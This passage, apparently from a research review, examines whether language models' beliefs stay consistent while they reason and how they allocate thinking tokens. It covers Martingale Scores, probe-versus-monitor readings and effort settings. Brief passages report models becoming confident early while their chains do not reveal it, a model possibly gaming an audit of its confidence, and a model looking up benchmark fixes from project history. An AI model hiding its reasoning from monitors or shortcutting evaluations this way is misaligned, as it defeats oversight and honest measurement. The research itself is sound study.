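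| Rule | o1-mini failures, platform questions | o1-mini failures, news questions | Correlation with Brier score, platform / news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and not-A add up to 100% | 58% | 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 |
| Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 |
| If A implies B, A is no more probable than B | 27% | 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 |
| P(A) · P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 |
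| P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not-B), weighted by P(B) and P(not-B) | 47% | 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 |

A reasoning model can evidently think before every forecast and still break elementary rules about half the time. The table doesn't show whether o1-mini would have done better or worse without thinking. o1-mini gave inconsistent answers to two wordings of the same question about as often as to a claim and its negation, so most of the negation failures may come from forecasts that vary between requests rather than from a failure to grasp negation. A model that forecasts 50% for an event on one request and 60% on another fails either check.

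The last column compares forecasters with each other. Those that were more consistent over all ten rules also forecast better, with correlations of 0.62 on the platform questions and 0.49 on the news questions. This is partly because more capable models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. But the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, the broad exam mentioned earlier, correlated less with their Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems to give a little extra information about forecasting, though Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters.

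ArbitrageForecaster spends extra computation directly on consistency. It asks a base model, GPT-4o-mini, for probabilities on a set of related questions, calculates the prices to which a bettor would move them, and reports the corrected price for the original question. The procedure can run on its own output. With the negation rule, each extra layer doubles the number of base forecasts, so four layers require 16.

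ArbitrageForecaster's corrections made the forecasts more consistent under the rules used for the correction, especially negation, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency under other rules. ArbitrageForecaster corrects only for the few trades its designers chose, whereas a logical inductor has to withstand every polynomial-time trader. A forecaster can pass the negation, rewording and weighted-average checks without any relevant knowledge by answering 50% to every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25.

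In the more recent *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues examine consistency over time rather than at one moment, by comparing a model's beliefs before and after its context grows. They argue that questions with known answers are a poor basis for such a test because they mix skill at the task with consistency.

### The slope of belief changes

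The weighted-average rule in the table has a counterpart over time, called the martingale property. Before a reasoner works through a question, its belief should equal the average of the beliefs it might end up with, weighted by how likely it thinks it is to reach each one. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim but expects to be 80% sure after an hour's thought has good reason to be 80% sure already. Large changes are consistent with this property, since a reasoner can be 70% sure while expecting to reach 90% or 50% with equal probability.

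He and colleagues test for violations with a statistic they call the Martingale Score. They take a belief from early in the reasoning and a later one for each of many questions, compute the change Δb, and fit a straight line:

Δb = β₀ + M · (early belief).

The score is the slope M, which should be zero, apart from sampling error, if the martingale property holds. A positive M means beliefs that start high tend to rise compared with beliefs that start low, as if the reasoning mostly confirmed the first impression. He et al. call this belief entrenchment.

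Take one claim that moves from 0.3 to 0.2 and another that moves from 0.7 to 0.8. The changes are −0.1 and +0.1, so

M = (0.1 − (−0.1)) / (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.5.

Nothing in these four numbers shows which beliefs were at fault. The early ones may have been too timid, or the later ones too extreme. Suppose there are many claims that move like each of these two. The outcomes then decide between the two readings:

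| Share of claims that turn out true | Early Brier score | Later Brier score | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of those starting at 0.3, 80% of those starting at 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.16 | Early beliefs too timid |
| 30% of those starting at 0.3, 70% of those starting at 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.22 | Later beliefs too extreme |

Both cases violate the martingale property, but only the second can fairly be called "entrenchment". In the first, the initial belief was too cautious, and thinking corrected it. M can also miss drift entirely. If every belief rises by 0.1 regardless of its starting point, the change is predictable but the slope is zero.

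### Measured slopes

He and colleagues tested six models from 2025 or earlier on three kinds of question: forecasts from the platforms Metaculus and Polymarket, opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. Each model reasoned step by step or debated a copy of itself. It did so without special instructions, with an instruction to be critical of its first opinion, and with an instruction to argue only for that opinion. M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations that used step-by-step reasoning. Averaging the published slopes for each kind of question gives:

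| Questions | Step-by-step reasoning | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Opinions | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Paper decisions | 0.06 | 0.14 |

These slopes describe the change over a single reasoning step, so the effect of a small slope can add up over many steps. If a belief of 0.5 does not change and the slope is 0.037 at every step, a belief of 0.7 rises to about 0.79 after ten steps. With a slope of 0.10, it would exceed 1, which is impossible for a probability, so slopes that large cannot persist through a long chain.

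He and colleagues give a higher average for step-by-step reasoning about papers, 0.086, which is the figure one gets by ignoring the minus signs on the three negative slopes. All three came from models told to argue only for their existing belief, the instruction that should have produced the most entrenchment. He and colleagues also conclude from a joint analysis of all the conditions that debate reduces entrenchment. Their slopes for forecasts and opinions fit this, but for paper decisions the slopes were more than twice as large in debate as in step-by-step reasoning. A turn in a debate may also be much longer than a step in a chain, so the two columns may not measure drift over equal amounts of text.

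DeepSeek-R1, the only one of the six models trained with reinforcement learning for long reasoning, was significantly less prone to entrenchment than the others. When its beliefs changed, they were also more likely to move towards the truth. This is the study's best sign that training to reason helps, but with only one such model, the effect of that training can't be separated from other differences between developers. He and colleagues say they did not study such models systematically.

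### Whose beliefs the slope describes

He and colleagues usually used GPT-4o as the judge, the model that reads the reasoning and scores the beliefs. They instructed it to report its own probability, as an independent observer, before the first step and after each step. M therefore measures how the reasoning changes a reader's belief, and the starting belief is partly the judge's own. If GPT-4o is unsure about a question, a good argument will raise its belief even if the model that wrote the argument was sure all along.

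The judge also receives the whole chain in one request. It has instructions to base each belief only on the steps up to that point, but it can see how the reasoning ends. Any look ahead pulls the early belief towards the later one, and this can create a positive slope where there is no drift. Suppose true beliefs start at 0.3 or 0.7 and then rise or fall by 0.1 with equal probability, so that M is zero. If the judge shifts each early belief a fifth of the way towards the later one, the numbers become:

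| True change | Early belief given by the judge | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.28 | −0.08 |
| 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.32 | +0.08 |
| 0.7 to 0.6 | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.72 | +0.08 |

The slope of the measured changes is 0.04, about the average that He and colleagues found for forecasts. Random error in the early beliefs pushes the slope in the opposite direction, because a reading that happens to be too high is usually followed by a lower one. The two errors could cancel out or leave a bias in either direction.

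He and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-4o, against three other models and two people. Its scores correlated at about 0.75 to 0.78 with the models' scores, and at 0.88 and 0.72 with the two people's, on about 20 problems each. This is good evidence that different readers interpret the text in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the judge didn't look ahead, since the people did the same task and could have made the same mistake.

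A better starting point would be the model's own probability before it reasons. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measures the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers when it answers directly, and studies how these affect the reasoning it then writes and the answer it draws from that reasoning. A slope that started from those probabilities would at least describe one model's beliefs rather than a mixture of two models' beliefs.

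### Drift and Brier scores

Outcomes can show whether a positive slope comes from early beliefs that were too cautious or later ones that were too extreme. He et al. compared the absolute value of the slope, M, with the Brier score in each condition. On forecasts, conditions with larger slopes had worse Brier scores. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For step-by-step reasoning, a slope of zero corresponded to a score slightly better than that, and a slope of 0.04 to a worse one.

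He and colleagues take the association between steeper slopes and worse forecasts as evidence that entrenchment harms accuracy. The association holds when they control for the model, the instructions and the type of reasoning, but it is still a comparison between conditions, and a condition in which models reason badly could produce both steeper slopes and worse forecasts without one causing the other. In their discussion of limitations, they say the study does not demonstrate the link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are noisy.

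Brier scores above 0.25 suggest that some later beliefs were too extreme, since setting them all to 50% would have improved the score. Showing that thinking made the beliefs worse would also require the Brier score of the early beliefs. He et al. report a related measure, the distance between a belief and the outcome (0 or 1), and find that reasoning tends to reduce it slightly.

That tendency does not by itself show that reasoning improved the beliefs, because this distance can shrink when beliefs become too extreme. In the second case of the worked example, 70% of the claims that start at 0.7 are true, so the early belief is exactly right. Its average distance from the outcome is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. When the belief rises to 0.8, the distance falls to 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, even though the Brier score gets worse. So reasoning could have moved the models' beliefs closer to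 the truth on average while making the models overconfident.

### What a trader could earn from drift

A trader who knew that a belief would drift from 0.7 to 0.8 could buy the claim early and sell it late, gaining $0.10 on each $1 ticket. The trader would sell the claim that falls from 0.3 to 0.2 early and buy it back late. Both trades close before anyone knows whether the claims are true. With real data, individual beliefs would often move against the trader, but a predictable average drift would still yield a profit over many questions.

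A logical inductor's probabilities cannot drift forever in a pattern that a polynomial-time strategy could find. If they did, a trader could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a logical inductor's expectation of its own later probability comes to match its present probability.

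A nonzero M in a few thousand chains doesn't refute the theorem. Strictly, no measurement on a language model could, because the theorem is about logical inductors. Even a logical inductor could drift predictably throughout a finite experiment, since the theorem, like the theory's other main guarantees, holds only in the long run. The theorem also concerns what the reasoner itself expects, whereas M is a slope that an outside observer fits to many different questions after seeing how all the beliefs moved. The reasoner may have had no way to foresee that slope.

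The slopes could still show that language models behave differently from logical inductors. A logical inductor adjusts its probabilities when a trader keeps winning, but a language model with fixed weights cannot do this from one separate question to the next. If its drift on forecasting questions is real, the same trade should keep working on new questions of the same kind until developers change the model. That persistence would be stronger evidence against the favourable view than the size of any one slope. The data from He and colleagues can't settle the matter, because the trader would have to trade at the model's own probabilities, and the prices in the data come from the judge.

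### Drift that dies out

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid the judge by using multiple-choice questions, where they can compute the model's exact probability for every option. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small model without reasoning training, answer the same common-sense question many times in a row, with all its earlier answers in view. They repeated the whole sequence many times and averaged the probabilities at each position.

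These averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled, whereas the martingale property requires them to stay level throughout. Putting five independently sampled answers in the prompt first removed most of the early drift. The researchers suggest that past answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, but that the summary is not useful until there are several answers. They also trained models to reduce the drift, and they report better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

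A logical inductor's predictable drift has to fade in the long run, so fading drift here looks encouraging for the parallel. But as Kim and colleagues point out, level averages are necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They are also weak evidence that the beliefs improved. An urn with one red and one black ball shows why. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. After the first draw, the share of red is 2/3 or 1/3, which averages to the original 1/2, and the average across runs stays at 1/2 forever. Yet each run settles on its own share, determined mostly by luck in the early draws. A model that conditions on its own answers could settle in the same way, without learning anything about the question.

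The sequences also contain only one answer after another, with no reasoning from what the model knows. The experiment shows that predictable drift can be temporary in a language model, but not that thinking removes it.

### Reading a belief in the middle of a chain

Both kinds of test would be more convincing with a direct reading of the model's belief at each point in its chain of thought. Sampling many continuations from a cut gives one reading, but the model may do much more thinking in each continuation. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes a more direct approach by Sondej and colleagues, who cut the chain partway through and asked the model how confident it was in the final answer. The paper also raises the objection that a model that recognises the question as an audit could report whatever confidence looks plausible.

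A model that has to answer after reading half a chain of thought will infer what it can from that text. Its answer shows what the partial chain supports, but the model might not have formed any belief about the final answer at that point in the original run.

*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* tries to avoid the interruption by training a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the right answer from the model's internal activations at a single token. The model, Gemma-3 27B, reasoned about 500 questions with two possible answers each, in chains averaging about 260 tokens. Over most of the last 100 tokens, the probe did little better than chance. Its accuracy began to rise about 40 tokens before the end and reached the model's own accuracy only in the last ten.

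On this evidence, the model used its chain as a scratchpad and worked out the answer at the end, without keeping a running belief. If that were true in general, the martingale property would have little to apply to, because there would be no early belief from which to predict a change. But the probe may have missed a belief, because it used one token at a time, while the relevant information could be spread over many. It also had only 500 independent examples from which to learn a pattern in about 5,000 dimensions. The probe could recover the answer earlier when the instructions had the model name its preferred answer before working out a probability.

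Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, reached nearly the opposite result with two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. A companion page from the interpretability company Goodfire, Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, sets out their three readings of belief:

| Reading | How it works | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A classifier uses activations from across the context to predict the final answer | Information inside the model |
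| Forced answer | An inserted prompt makes the model answer at once | What the model would say if stopped there |
| Monitor | Another model reads the chain so far and guesses the answer | What an outside reader could tell |

The probe could predict the model's final answer far earlier than the monitor could. The gap was widest on easy MMLU questions that mainly require recall. Boppana and colleagues conclude that on these questions the models became strongly confident, then kept writing without revealing it.

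These probes combined information from many tokens to predict the answer the model would give, whereas the Gemma probe used one token to predict the correct answer. The questions and models also differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model may settle early on answers it can recall and late on answers it has to work out. Either pattern is compatible with Yoon and colleagues' finding that stated confidence usually became better calibrated as a chain progressed, because that finding concerns the model's output when interrupted.

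The gap between probe and monitor matters for the Martingale Score because He and colleagues' judge acts as the monitor. Suppose a model is 90% sure of an answer from the start and explains why in ten steps. Its own belief hasn't moved, but a judge who begins at 60% and reads the explanation may end at 90%. Over many questions, the judge's beliefs would drift predictably towards the model's initial beliefs. The slope would then reflect how the model presents its reasoning, not whether it updates its beliefs properly.

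### One trace, two answers

The way an experimenter requests an answer can change it, even when the reasoning is held fixed. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) found this in a simple bidding task in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*. The prompt states what an item is worth to the model and lists five or seven possible bids, each with an estimated chance of winning. The model has to pick the bid with the highest expected profit, which is the chance of winning times the item's value minus the bid. If the item is worth $100, a bid of $60 with a 50% chance earns $20 on average and beats a bid of $80 with a 90% chance, which earns $18. Since the prompt contains all the information, the uncertainty is entirely logical.

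They tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and made each one write exactly 768 tokens of reasoning. They then read off the option letter to which the model gave the highest probability, using two methods on the same reasoning. In one, they asked for an answer while the model's reasoning block was still open. In the other, they first added the model's usual end-of-reasoning marker. They also used a program to find the choice stated in the reasoning, if there was one.

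The last column below shows how closing the block affected the quality of the bids. The effect is measured as the share of the gap that the model closed between its performance without reasoning and that of an exact calculator. The bids come from scenarios that Khaleti and colleagues built from eBay prices.

| Model | Letter matches stated choice, block open | Block closed | Change in share of gap closed |
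|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 57% | 95% | +43 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 96% | 97% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98% | 99% | +10 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 98% | 98% | +14 points |
| DeepSeek-8B | 89% | 89% | +6 points |
| Granite-8B | 91% | 96% | +5 points |

When Phi-4-mini stated a choice in its reasoning, that choice was the best option 94% of the time, but the letter it gave with the reasoning block still open was the best option only 55% of the time. An experimenter who looked only at those letters would have concluded that the model reasoned badly. In a second set of scenarios, from a simulated advertising market, Phi-4-mini narrowed the gap by 24% with the block open and by 81% with it closed.

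Khaleti and colleagues attribute the difference to the open block, but their two methods also used different wording, which could have caused some of the effect. The open version included an instruction to use the reasoning above and select the best option, while the closed version added only a short lead-in to the final answer. Whatever the cause, the model's apparent choice changed without any further thinking.

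The problem extends beyond models that contradict their own conclusions. Qwen3-14B's letters matched its stated choices equally well under both methods, yet closing the block still improved its bids by 14 points. Most of that gain must have come from chains that had not yet stated a choice, which are the ones experimenters interrupt to read a belief partway through. Using the same readout before and after thinking therefore also means keeping the block open both times or closing it both times.

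## Whether reasoning models act as if extra thinking has value

A model can give better answers after thinking for longer and still be poor at deciding when to think. It can also be good at deciding when to think without having any preference for thinking more. Each of these claims needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Thinking is useful to the model's answers | Answers improve with more thinking |
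| The model spends thinking where it is useful | Chain length depends on how much further thinking would help, what the answer is worth and what tokens cost |
| The model wants more thinking | The model gives up something else that it pursues in exchange for a larger budget |

The view that models' beliefs improve through deliberation requires only that thinking is useful. Logical induction has no bearing on the other two claims, because it doesn't cover which questions deserve thought. But those claims affect what we can infer from a long chain of thought. If models think longest where thinking helps most, a long chain suggests that the model had logical uncertainty about the question to remove. We can't infer this if the length comes from habit or a developer's setting.

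### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard account of when to think in 1991. In their account, a reasoner with a current belief b has to choose an action a, and can first carry out a computation c that will change its belief to some b′. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate the value of that computation as

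VOC(c, b) = E[maxₐ E(U(a) | b′) − maxₐ E(U(a) | b)] − cost(c),

where U(a) is the payoff from an action and the outer average runs over the beliefs that the computation might produce. The value is the expected payoff from the best choice after thinking, minus the expected payoff from the best choice now, minus the cost of thinking. The reasoner should carry out the computation with the highest value, and should act once no computation has a positive one.

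Suppose a model has to answer a yes-or-no question and gives "yes" a probability of 0.6. If it answers now, it will say yes and be right 60% of the time. One computation would move its belief to 0.9 or 0.3 with equal chance. At 0.9 it would say yes and be right 90% of the time, and at 0.3 it would say no and be right 70% of the time, so its expected accuracy would rise to 80%. Another computation would move its belief to 0.7 or 0.5 with equal chance. This would change the belief but leave expected accuracy at 60%, the average of 70% and 50%.

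Whether a gain in accuracy is worth having depends on the value of a right answer and the cost of the computation. If 5 cents of computation raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, and a right answer is worth $1, thinking has a net value of 20 − 5 = 15 cents. If a right answer is worth only 20 cents, the gain is worth 4 cents, which is less than the computation costs, so the model should answer straight away.

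The value of extra thinking also depends on how the model is scored. If the model has to report a probability along with its answer, thinking that leaves the answer unchanged can still help. For example, if more thinking is equally likely to move the probability from 0.6 to 0.7 or to 0.5, the expected Brier score falls from 0.24 to 0.23, a small improvement.

Looking only one step ahead can make thinking seem useless when it isn't. Suppose the first step takes the model's probability for one of two answers to either 0.7 or 0.5, and a second step could take it from 0.5 to either 0.7 or 0.3. The model would then always end up 70% sure of one answer or the other. The two steps together raise its expected accuracy from 60% to 70%, although the first step alone doesn't raise it at all. A language model's smallest step is a single token, which rarely changes an answer by itself, so a sensible stopping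 rule has to consider longer stretches of reasoning.

### Behaviour that would count as evidence

A model that weighed its thinking in this way would think more when the stakes were higher and less when tokens were more expensive. It would think most about questions of intermediate difficulty, because it could already answer easier ones and couldn't solve harder ones with a reasonable number of tokens. It would also stop without a solution when more thinking no longer seemed worth the tokens. A model that simply thinks longer on harder questions is responding to difficulty, which is only one factor in the value of more thinking.

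Evidence that a model wants to think longer must show that it will give up something else it wants to do so. An experimenter could award points for right answers and let the model exchange points for extra tokens, varying how many points each token takes, how many points each question is worth, and whether the tokens help. A model that uses thinking as a means to right answers should buy fewer tokens when each one takes more points, and none for questions it can already answer. If it kept buying tokens after seeing that they never helped, that would suggest either a preference for thinking itself or a habit left by training.

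### One budget for several questions

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested how models divide a single budget of reasoning tokens among the problems in an exam. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems and showed how many points each was worth. The model had to maximise its total score within the budget and could work on the problems in any order. The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two larger models, DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro. They split each chain of thought at the question labels to measure how many tokens each problem received.

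The average rank correlations across the models were:

| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tokens spent and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and points | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and used much of the budget on the early ones. As the exams grew from 5 to 20 questions, the share of questions on which the five smaller models did substantial work fell from 80% to 40%. DeepSeek-V4 Flash worked on an average of 4.5 questions in 10-question exams and 4.7 in 20-question exams. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency weakened when the budget became tighter and careful allocation mattered more.

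Fan and colleagues had each model solve every question separately, with up to 40,960 tokens, to find out which questions were worth attempting. They valued each question by dividing its points by the tokens the model used, and gave a value of zero to any it got wrong. In exams of ten questions with random points, 59% of the questions that a model worked on were among its best by this measure, exactly the share expected by chance, while 76% were among the earliest in the exam. About a third of the tokens went to questions that the model had got wrong when solving them separately. Fan and colleagues call these questions unsolvable for the model, but a model that failed once might succeed on another attempt.

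Telling the models to plan how to divide their thinking among the questions helped them reach more of them. In 20-question exams, the five smaller models did substantial work on 54% of the questions, up from 40%. But they didn't shift their thinking towards the questions worth more points.

The two DeepSeek-V4 models lost points by ignoring how much each question was worth. When easy questions carried the most points, these models scored 16 to 19 points lower if the hardest questions came first than if the easiest did. They mostly followed the given order and used up tokens on difficult questions that were worth little.

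The smaller models gave points some weight, although Fan and colleagues conclude that models are insensitive to value. The next table shows how closely these models followed the given order when the hardest questions came first. Only the points differ between columns.

| Model | Hard questions worth more | Equal points | Easy questions worth more |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
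| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55 | 0.26 | −0.25 |

Every model followed the given order least closely when the easy questions were at the back and worth the most points, and Qwen3-32B tended to work from the back. Points apparently influenced the order of work when the easiest questions were worth the most. When Fan and colleagues assigned points at random, their influence was too weak to see.

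The prompt gave the total number of tokens for the exam but no running count of those already used. Some of the failure may therefore come from difficulty tracking token use rather than from misjudging the value of more thinking. On exams of five questions, the models scored 2.6 points more on average when they divided the token budget themselves than when they solved each question separately with an equal share. With 20 questions, they scored 5.0 points less, although a model solving questions separately also avoids being distracted by the others.

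Fan and colleagues repeated the test with four of the models, asking them what short Python programs would return. The models followed the given order almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99, and the correlation between tokens and points was about 0.02.

### Difficulty, promised rewards and unused tokens

When models answer one question at a time, they tend to write longer reasoning chains for harder questions. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* compares successful and failed attempts at the same visual puzzle. People's successful attempts took about 27% longer than their failed ones, while the models' successful chains were about 21% shorter. The study suggests that people sometimes give up early when further search looks unpromising, whereas models keep going.

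Continuing a long attempt that ends in failure isn't necessarily a bad decision, though, because the outcome is unknown at the time. Each model also attempted each puzzle only once, so the study compares different models rather than repeated attempts by the same one. When the researcher analysed each model separately on a set of relational reasoning problems, its successful chains were longer than its failed ones. To test whether the models persist too long, the researcher proposes assigning token budgets at random and measuring how the chance of success changes.

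Models often leave much of their token budget unused, as Kraishan's results on cognitive biases showed. *TimeStampEval* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash typically used 600 to 850 thinking tokens on a text-search task, whether its budget was 1,000 or 20,000. In *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium setting used 7% to 20% of the tokens available to them. Requesting a specific length in the prompt also has a limited effect. According to *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on grade-school mathematics problems when asked for 256, and 735 when asked for 1,024. Its accuracy was about the same at every requested length.

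Such unused budgets are evidence against a general tendency to think as much as possible, since a model with that tendency would presumably use its whole budget. An exception is Gemini 3.8 Flash in a guessing game described in *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026). At its high setting, the model used 30,000 to 61,000 tokens thinking about a single move and sometimes ran out before finishing its answer. Raising the token limit only led to more thinking. Since the model can't win without answering, this looks more like a failure to stop than a sensible choice to think longer.

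Experimenters have tried to raise the stakes by promising models money. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), this usually changed a model's score by no more than two answers out of 20. *Artificial Effort* argues that language models have no effort to adjust because each query sets off a fixed computation. But a model that can write a longer or shorter chain of thought can adjust its computation, since every extra token takes another run through the network. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) counted the tokens written by Mistral 7B, a small model without reasoning training. The model averaged 452 tokens with no incentive, 440 with a promise of money and 470 under a threat of losing money. Neither incentive improved its performance. But a model has no use for money, so these results are weaker evidence of indifference to stakes than the exam results, where the instructions made points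 the goal.

### Effort settings

Most users control thinking through an effort setting. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, ran eight recent models at every available setting on mathematics, science, terminal and software-repair tasks. To see whether the models thought less on easy tasks, they examined the tasks that a model solved at every setting. On these tasks, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost for a software repair rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra-high effort.

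Sun and colleagues conclude that the effort setting acts more like a multiplier on computation than a ceiling. Extra checks can be reasonable even when they turn out to change nothing. A user who requests high effort has in effect signalled that avoiding mistakes matters more than saving tokens, and it isn't known in advance whether a solution that uses less computation would work.

At the top of the effort range, however, the results hardly justify the extra tokens. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that moving an agent from low to high effort raised its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but moving from high to maximum brought no measurable improvement. Tasks whose outcome stayed the same used 81% of the tokens added at maximum effort, and tasks that changed from failure to success used 12%.

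Higher effort can also lead a model to look up new information rather than think more. In the original software-repair benchmark, the project's history contained the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol looked it up on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra-high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, so some of the apparent benefit of thinking on this benchmark came from looking up the answer.

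Sun and colleagues also let models choose their own effort setting after reading the task description. This is the closest published test of whether a model can judge in advance how much thinking it needs. The models' choices did not consistently achieve a better trade-off between cost and success than random choices.

A simple rule did much better. It started each task at the lowest setting and tried again at the highest only if an outside check showed that the first attempt had failed. On the terminal tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time under this rule, compared with 83.0% when it always used its highest setting, and the cost was 17.4% lower. The rule benefits from a second attempt and a reliable check, neither of which the models had when choosing for themselves. Still, the result shows that matching effort to the task could produce savings, and that the models couldn't find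 them from the description alone.

### How training lengthens chains

A model can produce long chains of reasoning without weighing costs and benefits. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the average response of R1-Zero, a version of its R1 model trained by reinforcement learning alone, grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, while its accuracy in competition mathematics rose. Nobody had instructed it to think longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) explains that R1's reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format, so using more tokens carried no penalty.

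When the reward doesn't depend on the number of tokens used, training can favour much longer chains of thought for a small gain in accuracy. Suppose, for illustration, that chains of 1,000 tokens lead to a right answer 70% of the time and chains of 4,000 tokens 72% of the time. If a right answer is rewarded with 1 and a wrong one with 0, the average reward is 0.70 for the short chains and 0.72 for the long ones, so training favours the long chains, although they use four times as many tokens. If 0.00001 were subtracted from the reward for each token, the averages would be 0.70 − 0.01 = 0.69 for the short chains and 0.72 − 0.04 = 0.68 for the long ones, and training would favour the short chains.

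Reinforcement learning of this kind also rewards everything in a successful chain, including passages that contributed nothing. Some versions spread the penalty for a wrong answer evenly over its tokens, so each token in a long wrong answer is penalized less than each token in a short one. This can lengthen wrong answers without improving any answers.

R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training as its accuracy rose. This is evidence that thinking is useful, because longer chains of thought would have had little advantage if they hadn't led to more right answers. It is weak evidence that the model weighs the value of thinking for each question, and no evidence that it wants to think. Training selected for habits that worked across many problems, and the model keeps those habits when a user is paying for the tokens.

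The tendency to think longer on harder questions could also be a habit. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) considers whether models learn it from examples in which harder problems come with longer solutions. It argues that imitation can't be the whole explanation, because training also rewards many reasoning models for success. But reward-based training could teach the same habit if longer chains succeed more often on hard problems.

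Developers and users set much of the length of a model's reasoning. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that reasoning models can normally determine for themselves when to stop. When an experimenter extends a chain with "Wait" or cuts it short, its length therefore reflects the experimenter's choice rather than the model's.

### Training a price into the model

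The obvious remedy is to charge for tokens during training. De Sabbata and colleagues did this in 2024 with a reward based on the value of computation. For a question x with right answer y and a chain of thought z, the reward was

R = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − γ · (number of tokens in z).

The difference between the two logarithms measures how much the chain raises the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The procedure used γ = 0.1, so a chain ten tokens longer than another got a higher reward only if it made the right answer more than 2.7 times as probable as the shorter chain did. This is a strict requirement, but the procedure compared four chains for each question and kept those with above-average rewards, so it could keep a chain whose reward was negative.

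The trainer computes the reward afterwards using the right answer, whereas a reasoner applying Russell and Wefald's formula has to estimate the value of a computation beforehand. Training can make up for this difference only if the model learns to recognise from the question whether reasoning is likely to help.

De Sabbata and colleagues compared their method with one that rewarded only right answers. With their method, Llama-3.1-8B's average chain of reasoning was 146 tokens instead of 215, and its accuracy was 63.5% instead of 61.9%, a difference within the margin of error. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, wrote chains about half as long on questions it could originally answer without reasoning as on the others. But arithmetic questions needed written reasoning far more often than common-sense ones, so the model may have learned which types of question need it rather than judging each question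 individually.

A model can also learn to respond to a stated value. *e1* (2025) describes training a model with 1.5 billion parameters to adjust its thinking to a number in the prompt. In one version, the prompt described the number as points, and the model's reasoning chains became longer and more accurate as the number increased. The failure to respond to points in Fan and colleagues' exams is therefore not an inherent limit of language models. But a model that passes such a test may be responding to the points as it was trained to respond to similar numbers.

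Several developers now build similar trade-offs into their models, according to Sun and colleagues. The developers of Kimi K3 penalise attempts that exceed a token budget for the problem, and those of Inkling apply a penalty per token alongside a requested level of effort. These methods train a model to match a level of token use that someone else has chosen, but they don't ensure that it can identify which questions will benefit from more reasoning.

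*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that R1 did not reliably keep to a token budget stated in the prompt. In a small-scale experiment, the researchers trained a model with a reward for responses within 100 tokens of the requested length, and it learned to comply. Its accuracy rose when they asked for more thinking, but stayed below that of a model trained with the original reward, which ignored length.

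### Controllers outside the model

Some researchers leave the reasoning model unchanged and have another program decide how it should proceed. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with 4 billion parameters to do this. It reads the chain of thought as it grows, and at each paragraph break it can let the model continue, ask it to be more concise, tell it to skip unnecessary steps or tell it to conclude. During training, the controller earned a reward for a right answer and a bonus if the chain was also short. Wrong answers earned no bonus, so the controller had no incentive to stop early with one.

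With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as the reasoner, the controller raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks by 4.7 points and cut output length by 53%. The reasoner had evidently continued well past the point where its own thinking was still useful. With the larger R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, average accuracy on four benchmarks barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.1%, while the output was 46% shorter. These lengths exclude the controller's own computation, so the true saving in computation is smaller.

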